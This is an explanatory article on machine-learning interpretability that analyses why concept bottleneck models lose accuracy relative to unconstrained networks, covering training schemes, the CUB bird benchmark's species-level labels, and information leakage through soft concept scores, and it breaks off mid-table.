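# Accuracy gaps between concept bottleneck models and unconstrained neural networks

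## What a concept bottleneck model is and how its accuracy gap is defined

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A user can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any concept the model got wrong. An unconstrained network, trained to predict the label directly from the input, allows neither, but it can use any pattern in the input that helps. The accuracy gap is the task accuracy of this unconstrained network, called the black-box baseline, minus the task accuracy of the CBM, so it is negative when the CBM does better.

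Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote the model as f(g(x)), where the concept predictor g maps an input x to k concept values and the label predictor f maps them to the label y. In their bird task, x is a photograph, the concepts are 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and y is one of 200 species. In their medical task, x is a knee X-ray, the concepts are ten clinical signs that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and y is a four-level grade for the severity of osteoarthritis. Almost any existing network can be converted into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to k units and adding a loss that trains each unit to match one concept. Training requires concept labels for every example, but at test time the model needs only x.

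### Attribute classifiers before 2020

The two-step design is older than the name "concept bottleneck model". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as gender, hair colour and eyeglasses, ran all of them on each photograph, and passed the two lists of scores to a final classifier that made the decision. This beat the best published method of its day. Because many cues to a person's identity have no concise description in words, they also added "simile" classifiers, which score how closely a region of a face resembles the same region on one of 60 reference people. The two kinds of classifier together made fewer errors than either kind alone, so the trait scores had left out some useful information.

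Also in 2009, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling used a layer of attributes to recognise animals for which they had no training images, in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*. They trained classifiers for attributes such as shape and colour on images of other animals, then identified new animals by matching the predicted attributes to a description of each animal. Their dataset covers 50 animal classes and 85 attributes.

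Neither system was an end-to-end neural network, and according to Koh and colleagues, such networks soon became more accurate than designs of this kind. Researchers continued to use bottlenecks mainly in few-shot learning, where a concept shared between classes helps with a class that has few examples, and they came to believe that there was a trade-off between accuracy and interpretable concepts. From 2018, a few task-specific systems used the design again, including one for diagnosing retinal disease. The 2020 paper turned the design into a general method and tested whether the trade-off existed.

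The literature on CBMs has grown quickly since 2020. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Two of the papers date from 2020, two from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images, and the most common label predictor is a single linear layer.

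### Three ways to train the model

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, which differ in what f reads during training and in whether the label loss can change g. Write L for the label loss, which is large when the predicted label is wrong, and K for the concept loss, summed over all k concepts. With c for the true concepts and Σ for the sum over training examples, the schemes are:

| Scheme | The concept predictor g minimises | The label predictor f minimises |
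|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ K(g(x), c) | Σ L(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ K(g(x), c) | Σ L(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L(f(g(x)), y) + λ K(g(x), c)] | the same sum, together with g |
| Black-box baseline | Σ L(f(g(x)), y) | the same sum, together with g |

Under independent training, f is trained only on true concepts, so its inputs first contain g's mistakes at test time. Sequential training removes that mismatch by training f on g's predictions. If g often confuses grey wings with black ones, f can learn to put less weight on wing colour. Joint training also uses the label loss to update g.

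The weight λ controls how far this reshaping can go. Suppose a small distortion in the "bone spurs" score would lower the label loss by 0.05 and raise the concept loss by 0.1. The distortion lowers the joint loss whenever λ is below 0.5, and training then tends to adopt it. As λ approaches zero, the concept loss stops affecting training and the joint model becomes the black-box baseline. The joint model approaches the sequential model as λ grows without limit, because no improvement in label loss can then outweigh an increase in concept loss.

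The best value of λ depends on the task. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest task accuracy on held-out validation data while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task. Because they chose λ largely for task accuracy, a user who wanted more faithful concepts might have to accept a larger gap than the one they report for a joint model.

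### Hard concepts, soft concepts and interventions

A second design choice concerns the form in which concepts reach f. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish hard concepts, which f receives as yes/no values, from soft concepts, which it receives as probabilities. (Soft concepts here also include the raw scores from which a network computes those probabilities; the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues pass on such scores.)

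A hard CBM accounts for uncertainty about the concepts by averaging the label predictions for every possible combination of yes/no values, weighting each prediction by the probability that g gives to that combination. With 112 concepts there are about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so in practice the model averages over a sample of them. A soft CBM instead passes the probabilities directly to f. Soft concepts usually give better label predictions, and most published CBMs use them, but they also allow leakage, meaning that the probabilities carry information about the label that the named concepts do not express.

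In an intervention, a user corrects a predicted concept by hand, replacing it with its true value, and f recomputes the label. On the knee task, the user can substitute the true value directly. Where f reads raw scores, no true score exists, so Koh and colleagues set the score to the 5th percentile of its training values for an absent concept and to the 95th for a present one. An intervention changes a value inside the model and does not imply that the concept causes the label in the world. Correcting a wrong "swelling" value can improve the predicted grade even if swelling merely accompanies arthritis.

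Correcting a concept works because of the bottleneck. If a network instead predicts the concepts and the label side by side from the same features, changing a concept output does not change the label. In a model with a side channel, a path from x to y that bypasses the concepts, a correction does affect the label, but the side channel may still carry the old evidence about that concept and influence the label too.

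### What the gap compares

Task accuracy is the share of test inputs for which f(g(x)) gives the right label. Concept accuracy is the share of individual concepts that g predicts correctly, averaged over all concepts. A model can have high concept accuracy and still mislabel many inputs. For example, a bird model that is right on 95% of its 112 attributes still gets five or six wrong per photograph on average, and f predicts the species from a list that includes those errors. The accuracy gap compares only task accuracy, measured without interventions. For the knee grades, Koh and colleagues measure the size of the error instead of the share of right answers, so the gap is the CBM's error minus the baseline's.

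Their baseline, which they call the standard model, has the same architecture as the CBM, including the narrow layer, but is trained without the concept loss. They also trained a version without the narrow layer, since ordinary networks do not have one. Later work often uses other baselines, so an accuracy gap is hard to interpret without knowing which network the CBM was compared with.

Concept bottleneck models assume that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, written y ⊥ x | c. Whether any accuracy gap should exist depends on this assumption. If it holds, anyone who knows the true concepts would learn nothing more about the label by looking at the image. Havasi and colleagues write the same condition as I(y; x | c) = 0, where I(y; x | c) is the conditional mutual information, the amount of information x still gives about y once c is known. The condition does not require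 the concepts to cause the label. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes the assumption as implicit and says it makes the concepts a sufficient statistic for predicting the label.

The assumption is plausible for the knees, because radiologists use those same signs to assign the grade. It is more doubtful for birds, because two species may share every listed attribute and differ in an unlisted one.

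### Splitting the gap in two

A single number for the gap does not distinguish between two problems. The concept list may lack information that the label depends on, which a better concept predictor cannot supply, or the list may be adequate but the concept predictor g may be inaccurate, in which case adding concepts is the wrong remedy. The best accuracy that any predictor could reach from the true concepts separates the two cases.

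Call the accuracy of the black-box baseline U, the accuracy of the CBM M, and this best accuracy from true concepts B. The best possible rule looks at each combination of concepts and picks the label that most often goes with it, so B = Σ P(c) · max P(y | c), where the sum runs over concept combinations and the maximum over labels. Then

U − M = (U − B) + (B − M).

This identity holds for any three numbers, but it is useful here because its two terms measure different losses. The information term, U − B, is the accuracy lost by relying on the concept list even when every concept is right. The prediction term, B − M, is the accuracy the CBM loses because g makes mistakes and because f may be too simple or badly fitted.

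In a toy task with three independent concepts, each true half the time, the label is "yes" when at least two of them hold. If one concept is missing, the remaining two agree half the time and determine the label. When they disagree, the label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". So B = ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports the same 75% for a toy task with one of three balanced concepts missing. If an unconstrained network solves the task perfectly, the information term is 25 points. A CBM that reaches 72% then has a gap of 28 points, of which only three come from prediction.

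Leakage can make the prediction term negative, so a small gap is weak evidence that the concepts are sufficient. Suppose another CBM with the same two concepts reaches 95%. Its gap is only 5 points, made up of 25 points of missing information and −20 points of prediction. The two concepts alone could not give this accuracy, so their scores must also contain information about the third. The 2021 paper reported signs of the same behaviour in jointly trained models, where the bottleneck seemed to pass on more information than the known concepts contain when λ was small.

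The information term can also be negative, and it cannot be positive if the independence assumption holds. Under that assumption, the label probabilities for an image are an average over the concept combinations the image might show, and guessing from that average cannot succeed more often than guessing from the true combination. A positive information term therefore means that the assumption fails. A zero or negative term does not show that the assumption holds, because a poorly trained baseline lowers U and can hide missing information. For the same reason, and because of leakage, Knab and colleagues' claim that performance "necessarily degrades" when the concept set is incomplete is too strong.

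The prediction term can be divided further by giving the trained f the true concepts, as if a user had intervened on all of them. The shortfall from B is then due to f alone. A linear f, for instance, cannot express "exactly one of these two concepts holds", however good g is. Any accuracy the model loses by using predicted concepts instead is due to g. This division is cleanest under independent training, because in the other two schemes f has adapted to g's scores, and true concepts differ from the inputs it was trained on.

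Havasi and colleagues name two causes for the weak performance of hard CBMs. An insufficient concept set falls under the information term, and an inflexible concept predictor falls under the prediction term. When g predicts each concept separately, it cannot represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other, so it gives some probability to animals that have both.

Nobody can compute B exactly for a real dataset, since most combinations of 112 attributes never occur in it. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines a related quantity, the lowest error that any label predictor could reach from a model's concept representation. But it measures that error against the original network's outputs, so a concept set can score perfectly by reproducing the network's mistakes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept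 Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, come closer to measuring B. They train several kinds of classifier on each bird photograph's annotated concepts, without the image, and take the best test accuracy as a "concept-only reference accuracy".

They do not treat the estimate as a strict upper bound, because annotators' mistakes lower it and an image model may pick up gradations of evidence that a yes/no label omits. A CBM can therefore score somewhat above the estimate without leaking much, but a much higher score needs an explanation. The estimate also depends on which labels are treated as true. Saralajew and colleagues used labels recorded for each photograph and excluded those recorded once per species, because a classifier can identify a species from its fixed list of attributes without any evidence from the photograph.

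## The bird benchmark and its species-level concept labels

The standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models is CUB-200-2011, or CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Most species have about 60 photographs. Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011) gathered the photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr and used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter and annotate them. The workers answered 28 multiple-choice questions about each bird, covering features such as belly colour and beak shape. The answer options make up 312 yes/no attributes, including 15 for belly colour, and come from an online tool for identifying birds.

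One worker, who was not a bird expert, labelled the attributes in each photograph and rated how certain each answer was, on a four-point scale that starts at "not visible". Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels contain more errors and are more subjective than species labels. The species are also hard to tell apart. Some pairs, including many sparrows, look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers, and the dataset's 2011 baseline system identified the correct species in only 10.3% of uncropped photographs.

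### The gaps measured in 2020

By 2020 neural networks had made the task much easier. For the concept predictor g, Koh and colleagues fine-tuned Inception-v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their label predictor f was a single linear layer. The table gives the share of the 5,794 test photographs that each model assigned to the wrong species. The ± values are two standard deviations over repeated training runs.

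| Model | Task error | Gap to the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% ± 1.2 | 6.5 points |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% ± 0.6 | 6.8 points |
| Joint CBM, raw concept scores | 19.9% ± 0.6 | 2.4 points |
| Joint CBM, scores passed through a sigmoid | 22.4% | 4.9 points |
| Standard model (black-box baseline) | 17.5% ± 0.8 | 0 |
| Standard model without the narrow layer | 17.3% ± 0.3 | −0.2 points |
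| Multitask network | 16.2% ± 0.2 | −1.3 points |

Koh and colleagues called these accuracies comparable, which is generous for the independent and sequential models. The sequential model makes 39% more mistakes than the standard one, or about 390 more on the test set. The joint model closes most of the gap, but the remaining 2.4 points exceed the variation between training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

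The independent and sequential models differ by less than that variation, so training f on g's mistakes had no clear benefit on this task. Letting the label loss reshape the concept scores reduced error by more than four points, but part of that benefit depended on passing raw scores to f. When the researchers converted the scores to probabilities with a sigmoid before passing them to f, the joint model's gap doubled, and they suspected that the sigmoid makes training harder. The multitask network, which predicts attributes and species together without a bottleneck, had the lowest error. Attribute labels can therefore help a network that does not have to rely on them alone.

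The absolute accuracies may be somewhat too high. Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have seen some of the test photographs. All the models in the table started from the same pretrained network, so the overlap is less of a problem for the gaps between them than for their individual accuracies.

### How 312 attributes became 112

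Before training, Koh and colleagues replaced the workers' answers with a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph received the label "black wings", including any in which a branch hides the wings. Otherwise, they all received the label "no black wings". The researchers then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 of the 200 species, which left 112 of the 312.

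These labels are class-level, which in this dataset means species-level. Each of the 11,788 photographs has 112 labels, which makes 1.3 million in all, but they all come from a table with one row for each of the 200 species and one column for each of the 112 concepts. The workers' original answers are instance-level, or per-image, labels.

To see what the vote changes, suppose there are three species with five photographs each, and three attributes: black wings, red belly and long beak. The code 110 means a photograph has black wings and a red belly but not a long beak. The example omits the removal of rare attributes.

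| Species | Per-image labels of its five photographs | Species-level label for all five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 110 | 100 |
| B | 110, 110, 100, 010, 010 | 110 |
| C | 011, 011, 111, 010, 100 | 011 |

The worker who annotated the last photograph of species C saw black wings but neither a red belly nor a long beak. The vote changes that photograph's label to 011, the opposite on all three attributes. A concept predictor trained on the voted labels must learn to output 011 for it. If the worker described the photograph correctly, the only evidence for that output is the bird's resemblance to species C in other ways.

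The vote also changes how much the true concepts reveal about the species. After the vote, each species has its own code, so the code determines the species, and the best accuracy from true concepts, B, is 100%. Before the vote, different species can share a code. For example, six photographs have the code 100 and four of them are of species A, so guessing A for that code is right four times out of six. Guessing the most common species for each code classifies 11 of the 15 photographs correctly, so B is 73%.

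### Looking up concepts from the species

The real dataset behaves like the example. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the vote gives each of the 200 species a unique list of attributes. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) replaced all of a trained CBM's predicted concepts with the voted values, and its task error fell to 0%.

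With species-level labels, then, B is 100%. The standard model of Koh and colleagues has an accuracy U of 82.5% and their independent CBM an accuracy M of 76.0%, so the gap splits as

U − M = (82.5 − 100) + (100 − 76.0) = −17.5 + 24.0 = 6.5 points.

The information term is negative because the true concepts give f information about the species that the photograph may not show. The entire gap comes from prediction, so adding attributes could not close it. A small gap on this benchmark also does not show whether the 112 attributes are enough to identify a bird from what is visible. The independence assumption, y ⊥ x | c, holds trivially here because the concept list determines the species.

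A network can also reach high accuracy without detecting the attributes, by recognising the species from any cue in the photograph and then outputting that species' row of the table, from which f recovers the species. Saralajew and colleagues compare this to using a lookup table. Any black-box classifier could become a CBM this way, with no accuracy gap.

Concept accuracy would not show whether a model identifies the species and then looks up its concepts. If Koh and colleagues' standard model did this, it would get all 112 concepts right for the 82.5% of photographs whose species it recognises. If the wrongly chosen species shared 80% of its attribute values with the right one, overall concept accuracy would be 0.825 + 0.175 × 0.8 = 96.5%. Koh and colleagues reported 96.6% for their independent and sequential models and 96.9% for the joint model. The 80% is an assumption, so the match does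 not show that their models use lookup, but their concept accuracies are not evidence against it either.

A concept accuracy of 96.6% means an average of nearly four wrong attributes per photograph. If those mistakes were independent, only about 2% of photographs would have all 112 attributes right. Shin and colleagues found that task error climbs steeply with the number of wrong attributes, and that a single one raises it by 25%. Since the model still names the right species 76% of the time, it probably gets few or no attributes wrong in most photographs and many wrong in the rest. Lookup would produce this pattern, because a model that picks the wrong species also assigns that species' attributes. Ordinary variation in difficulty would produce it too, because many attributes are hard to see on a distant or badly lit bird.

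Shin and colleagues also showed that a label predictor trained on voted labels can fail when given an accurate description of the photograph. They took photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly and applied a common intervention rule that sets attributes of hidden body parts to "absent". The error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern with its wings out of view still has the voted label "black wings", and the predictor needs that value to recognise the species.

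### How well the labels describe the photographs

The October 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels produced by the vote with the workers' original answers for all 112 attributes of each photograph. The two matched in about 82% of cases, which leaves about 20 mismatched attributes per photograph. Counting only the answers that workers had marked as definite discarded nearly half of the cases but raised agreement only to about 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the mismatches.

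Some mismatches arise because a feature typical of the species is hidden in the photograph. Others arise because the vote erases real variation within a species, such as differences between males and females. Workers also made mistakes, in one case describing the body and tail of a bird when only its head was visible. In 64–65% of the mismatches, the worker marked an attribute as present but the species-level label is "absent". This means that roughly 12% of all labels are "absent" for an attribute the worker reported seeing, and 6% are "present" for one the worker did not report.

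The workers' answers match the species-level labels 82% of the time, only slightly more often than a rule that always answered "absent" would. About 80% of the concept values in CUB are "absent", according to Shin and colleagues.

A concept predictor that reproduced every worker's answer perfectly would thus score about 82% against species-level labels. The joint CBM in the audit scored 94.8%. A model can exceed 82% by correcting workers' errors or by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the second can take a model well above 82%. In their own cross-check, a joint CBM trained only on per-image labels matched those labels in just 80% of cases but matched the species-level labels in 84%. It had probably averaged out some of the workers' errors, though it may also have learned what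 is typical of each species. Its 84% is still about 11 points below the score of the model trained on species-level labels.

### Accuracy from the attributes alone

The concept-only reference accuracy of Saralajew and colleagues is an estimate of B for per-image labels. They predicted the species from the workers' answers using logistic regression, a two-layer neural network and gradient-boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, with a test accuracy of 37.5%. Random guessing would give 0.5%, so the answers contain much information about the species, but not nearly enough to explain the accuracy of published CBMs.

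The researchers also trained joint CBMs on the photographs, once with each kind of label. The attributes and the backbone, the pretrained network that turns a photograph into features, were the same both times. The CBM reached 72.6% with species-level labels and 58.2% with per-image labels. (Neither figure is directly comparable with the 80.1% of Koh and colleagues' joint model, because the audit used a smaller backbone, ResNet-18, and gave the concept loss a different weight.) The audit reports no black-box baseline, so U is unknown, but the two-term split still yields a partial answer:

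| | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from true concepts, B | 100% | about 37.5% |
| Accuracy of the joint CBM, M | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| Prediction term, B − M | 27.4 points | −20.7 points |
| Information term, U − B | zero or negative | at least 20.7 points if U is at least M |

An unconstrained network would normally do at least as well as the CBM with the same backbone, because a joint CBM becomes that network when the concept loss has zero weight. If so, the information term for per-image labels is at least 20.7 points. It would be 45 points if U were 82.5%, as in Koh and colleagues' experiment with a stronger backbone. The total gap would then be only 24.3 points, because the prediction term of −20.7 would offset almost half of the information term.

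The same benchmark therefore supports opposite conclusions about the accuracy gap, depending on the concept labels. Species-level labels contain all the information needed to identify the species, so the gap comes from errors in the concept predictor. Per-image labels omit much of that information, yet the CBM is more accurate than they seem to allow.

The joint CBM's concept predictions make that accuracy more puzzling. With per-image labels, its concept accuracy was 80.2%, but most attributes are absent from most photographs, so AUC is a more informative measure. AUC is the probability that a photograph with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it, and guessing gives 50%. The joint CBM's AUC was 64%, compared with 89% for the model trained on species-level labels. Yet from these scores, f still identified the correct species out of 200 more than half the time. Leakage is the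 obvious possible explanation, and the audit's probes and ablations test for it.

The size of the negative term is uncertain, however, since Saralajew and colleagues offer 37.5% as the middle of a plausible range, not as a strict ceiling. Workers' mistakes and the yes/no format both lower this figure. Because g was trained on thousands of answers, it may estimate what a typical worker would say more reliably than any single worker does. The classifiers behind the 37.5% also had little training data. The usual training split holds 4,796 photographs, about 24 per species, which may be too few to find the best rule for combining 112 noisy answers. All of this pushes the estimate below the true B. A second set of annotations for the same photographs would show how much the workers' mistakes lower it.

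### Annotation noise and the case for voting

Koh and colleagues introduced the vote because individual answers were noisy. Many attributes are similar, so one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that birds of one species can differ with sex and age, and that body parts may be hidden, but judged it "mostly true" that birds of the same species share attributes. Shin and colleagues gave the same reason for using voted labels in most of their experiments.

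Voting is very effective against random errors. Each species has about 30 photographs in the official training set. If workers were right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority of 30 answers would be wrong less than once in a thousand votes. But voting cannot remove an error that most workers share, such as missing a feature that is hidden in most photographs. It also overwrites correct labels for birds that differ from most of their species.

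Shin and colleagues examined the effect in black terns. Most photographs of the species show black underparts, but some show white ones. A model trained on majority-vote labels identified the white-bellied birds correctly when it mistakenly predicted black underparts. If it predicted white, it could get the species wrong, so a user who corrected "black" to "white" could cause the model to misidentify the bird. The researchers worried that voting on labels in data about people would similarly assign the majority's attributes to everyone in a group.

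The noise defence explains why species-level labels make better training targets, but it does not justify scoring concept predictions against them as though they described the individual photograph. Species-level labels may have produced the 14.4-point gap between the audit's two joint CBMs because they were cleaner, or because each of the 112 labels gave the network another hint about the species. The comparison cannot separate these two effects.

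### Other tests with per-image labels

Shin and colleagues also trained CBMs on CUB without the vote. They gave f a second layer so that it could learn a more complex rule, and retuned the training settings. Interventions then made the model worse. Correcting concepts in random order, or starting with the most uncertain, did not reduce task error. Starting with the most mistaken concepts helped at first, but the error began to rise after about ten corrections. The audit's low estimate of B may explain this. Each correction replaces a score computed from the photograph with one worker's yes or no, so once every concept is corrected, the model predicts from those answers alone.

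*Object Recognition with Human in the Loop Intelligent Frameworks* (2019) used the first version of the bird dataset, which has 6,033 photographs, and combined image classifiers with people's answers to questions about the bird. For some photographs, the answers alone did not give the correct classification, even after people had answered every available question.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, studied the effect of the labels on a task without annotation errors. Their synthetic images show three playing cards, the concepts are the individual cards, and the label is the rank of the poker hand. They traced which pixels contributed to each concept score. With per-image labels and varied hands, typically 70–80% of the positive contribution came from the correct card. In a class-level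 version, where each rank always appeared as the same three cards, most concepts relied on the wrong parts of the image. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference. The class-level cards are an extreme case, because some cards, such as the two and four of hearts, always appear together and the model cannot learn from training which is which. Bird attributes appear in different combinations across 200 species, which should make them easier to separate.

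Species-level labels are still in common use. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (October 2026) trains on the same 112 voted attributes. It also uses Animals with Attributes 2, a dataset of 37,322 images whose 85 attributes are likewise fixed for each of its 50 animal classes. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people judged photographs of two sparrow species with the help of a CBM's concepts. The species-level labels included features that were not visible in some photographs, so the researchers kept only photographs that showed all the relevant body parts.

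## How concept scores carry information beyond the concepts

The joint CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on per-image bird labels was about 20 points more accurate than the annotated attributes alone seemed to allow. Extra accuracy like this can arise because concept scores are numbers. A concept such as "black wings" has only two values, but many different scores count as "yes". The exact score can vary with other features of the image, and the label predictor f can learn to use that variation.

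### Two photographs with the same concepts

Suppose a model scores two birds of different species on two concepts, "black wings" and "red belly". Both birds have black wings, and neither has a red belly.

| | Score for "black wings" | Score for "red belly" | Hard concepts | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | yes, no | A |
| Photograph 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes, no | B |

With a cut-off of 0.5, all four concept predictions are correct. The named concepts don't distinguish the two species, so a hard CBM passes the same two values to f for both photographs. It must therefore predict the same species twice and get one wrong. A soft CBM can distinguish them by using the model's confidence in each concept. The first score exceeds the second by 0.7 for photograph 1 and by 0.2 for photograph 2, so a soft CBM can get both right by predicting "A" whenever the difference is more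 than 0.45.

Joint training encourages this. In this example, both losses are the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If photograph 2 also had scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the best f could do would be to give each species a probability of 50%, and the label loss would be 0.69 per photograph. Changing the scores for photograph 2 to 0.6 and 0.4 lets f give the right species a probability of, for example, 90% for each photograph, which lowers the total label loss by 1.18. The change raises the concept loss by only 0.69, so it lowers the joint loss for any concept weight λ below about 1.7. Koh and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 for birds, so the increase in concept loss would add less than 0.01 to the joint loss.

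The bird model has 112 such scores. Together they can act as a vector of unnamed features, like the hidden layer of an ordinary network. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept loss requires each score to encode its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In principle, a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

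Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use mutual information to distinguish two forms of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a predicted concept Ĉᵢ contains more information about the label Y than the true concept Cᵢ does, so I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). In interconcept leakage, Ĉᵢ contains more information about another concept Cⱼ than Cᵢ does, so I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). These inequalities can miss some leakage, because a noisy score may contain less total information about the label than the true concept does and still contain some that the true concept lacks.

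Parisini and colleagues illustrated both forms with a synthetic task in which the label is "yes" if either of two concepts holds. When λ was 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and with the label. When λ was 0.01, their distribution resembled the label's more than the concept's. The two concepts fully determine the label in this task, so leakage can arise even when the concept set is complete.

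### Early demonstrations

Leakage can also occur without joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* describes a sequential CBM trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data excluded every 4 and 5, so both concepts were false for every image, and a model given the true concepts could do no better than the 50% accuracy of guessing. The CBM reached 69%, although the label loss had never affected its concept predictor.

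The researchers' explanation is that a predicted probability depends on how far an input lies from the classifier's decision boundary, so it preserves some information about where each image lies relative to the others. Both concept scores correlated with the main direction in which the digits vary (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. Randomly defined, meaningless concepts also captured much of the variation between images. The advantage of soft scores over hard ones grew with the number of random concepts, as expected if the scores work together as a feature vector.

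The same researchers measured how well joint training can make up for a missing concept. In their toy task, three concepts decide the label, but the model had only two. The best AUC that two yes/no concepts allow in this task is 0.875, and a network given their true values reached that limit. The joint CBM reached 0.999, and each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit to the bottleneck did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes encoded information about the other two.

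Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, ran a similar test on real images. They trained CBMs on the knee X-rays using one of the ten clinical signs at a time, and compared them with a predictor that read the true value of that sign. The table gives the root mean square error for the severity grade, where lower is better.

| Model | One sign: average of ten runs | One sign: range | All ten signs |
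|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.47 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.64 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.68 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true signs | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Removing nine of the ten signs raised the true-sign predictor's error from 0.16 to 0.69, but raised the joint CBM's error only from 0.42 to 0.47. Most of the joint CBM's information about the grade evidently came from something other than the remaining sign's value. Its error alone could therefore mislead someone into thinking that one sign is nearly enough to grade a knee.

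Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only scheme that makes a CBM work as intended. The sequential models did much better than the joint ones on this test, but for every sign, their error was equal to the true-sign predictor's or lower, by up to 0.09. Some of that difference may not be leakage, because the signs are graded and a predicted value between two grades can be legitimate evidence that a sign is borderline.

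### What hard concepts cost in accuracy

Havasi and colleagues proposed hard CBMs as a remedy for leakage. To recover some of the lost accuracy, they also introduced an autoregressive version, which predicts the concepts in sequence, each based partly on the earlier ones.

Almudévar and colleagues later compared this version with soft CBMs on five image datasets, withholding some of the concepts from them. Two of the datasets, Shapes3D and MPI3D, show simple objects. In both, the label is the object's shape, and the concepts are other properties of the scene that predict shape only weakly.

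| Dataset | Concepts kept | Black-box baseline | Soft CBM | Autoregressive hard CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 12 of 27 attribute groups | 77.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 20 of 85 attributes | 91.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 64 of 143 attributes | 72.1% | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| Shapes3D | weak predictors only | 100.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% |
| MPI3D | weak predictors only | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% |

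On the two synthetic datasets, leakage accounts for nearly all of the soft CBM's accuracy. The model identified almost every shape from concepts that carry little information about shape, and its accuracy fell by 70 points or more when it had to use hard values. On the three photograph datasets, using hard values lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 4.9 points. The soft CBM equalled or beat the black-box baseline on CUB and CIFAR-10 even though more than half of the concepts were missing, so the researchers could not tell from a near-zero gap whether the concept set was complete.

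The small loss of accuracy on CUB does not rule out substantial leakage. Concept accuracy in this experiment was about 96%, which suggests that the researchers used species-level labels. With such labels, even part of the attribute list narrows down the species considerably, and a model can still infer attributes from a species it has recognised when the scores are rounded to "yes" or "no".

Yes/no concept predictions can also carry extra information about the label, because a trained network makes mistakes and their pattern can depend on the label. If a model wrongly reports a red belly for nearly every bird of one species, f can use the mistake to recognise that species. Parisini and colleagues say that no leakage can occur in a hard CBM, by which they mean one with independent training and yes/no values. That holds for information in the exact value of a score, but not for information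 in the pattern of mistakes.

### Probing the scores in the bird audit

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much species information remains in concept scores after rounding. They fitted new linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the species from only the concept scores of trained models. One probe used the continuous scores and another used the rounded scores. The table compares the probes' accuracy with the model's own, for the joint CBM and for a concept embedding model (CEM), which passes f a vector for each concept instead of a single score.

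| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on continuous scores | Probe on yes/no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Joint CBM, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| CEM, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

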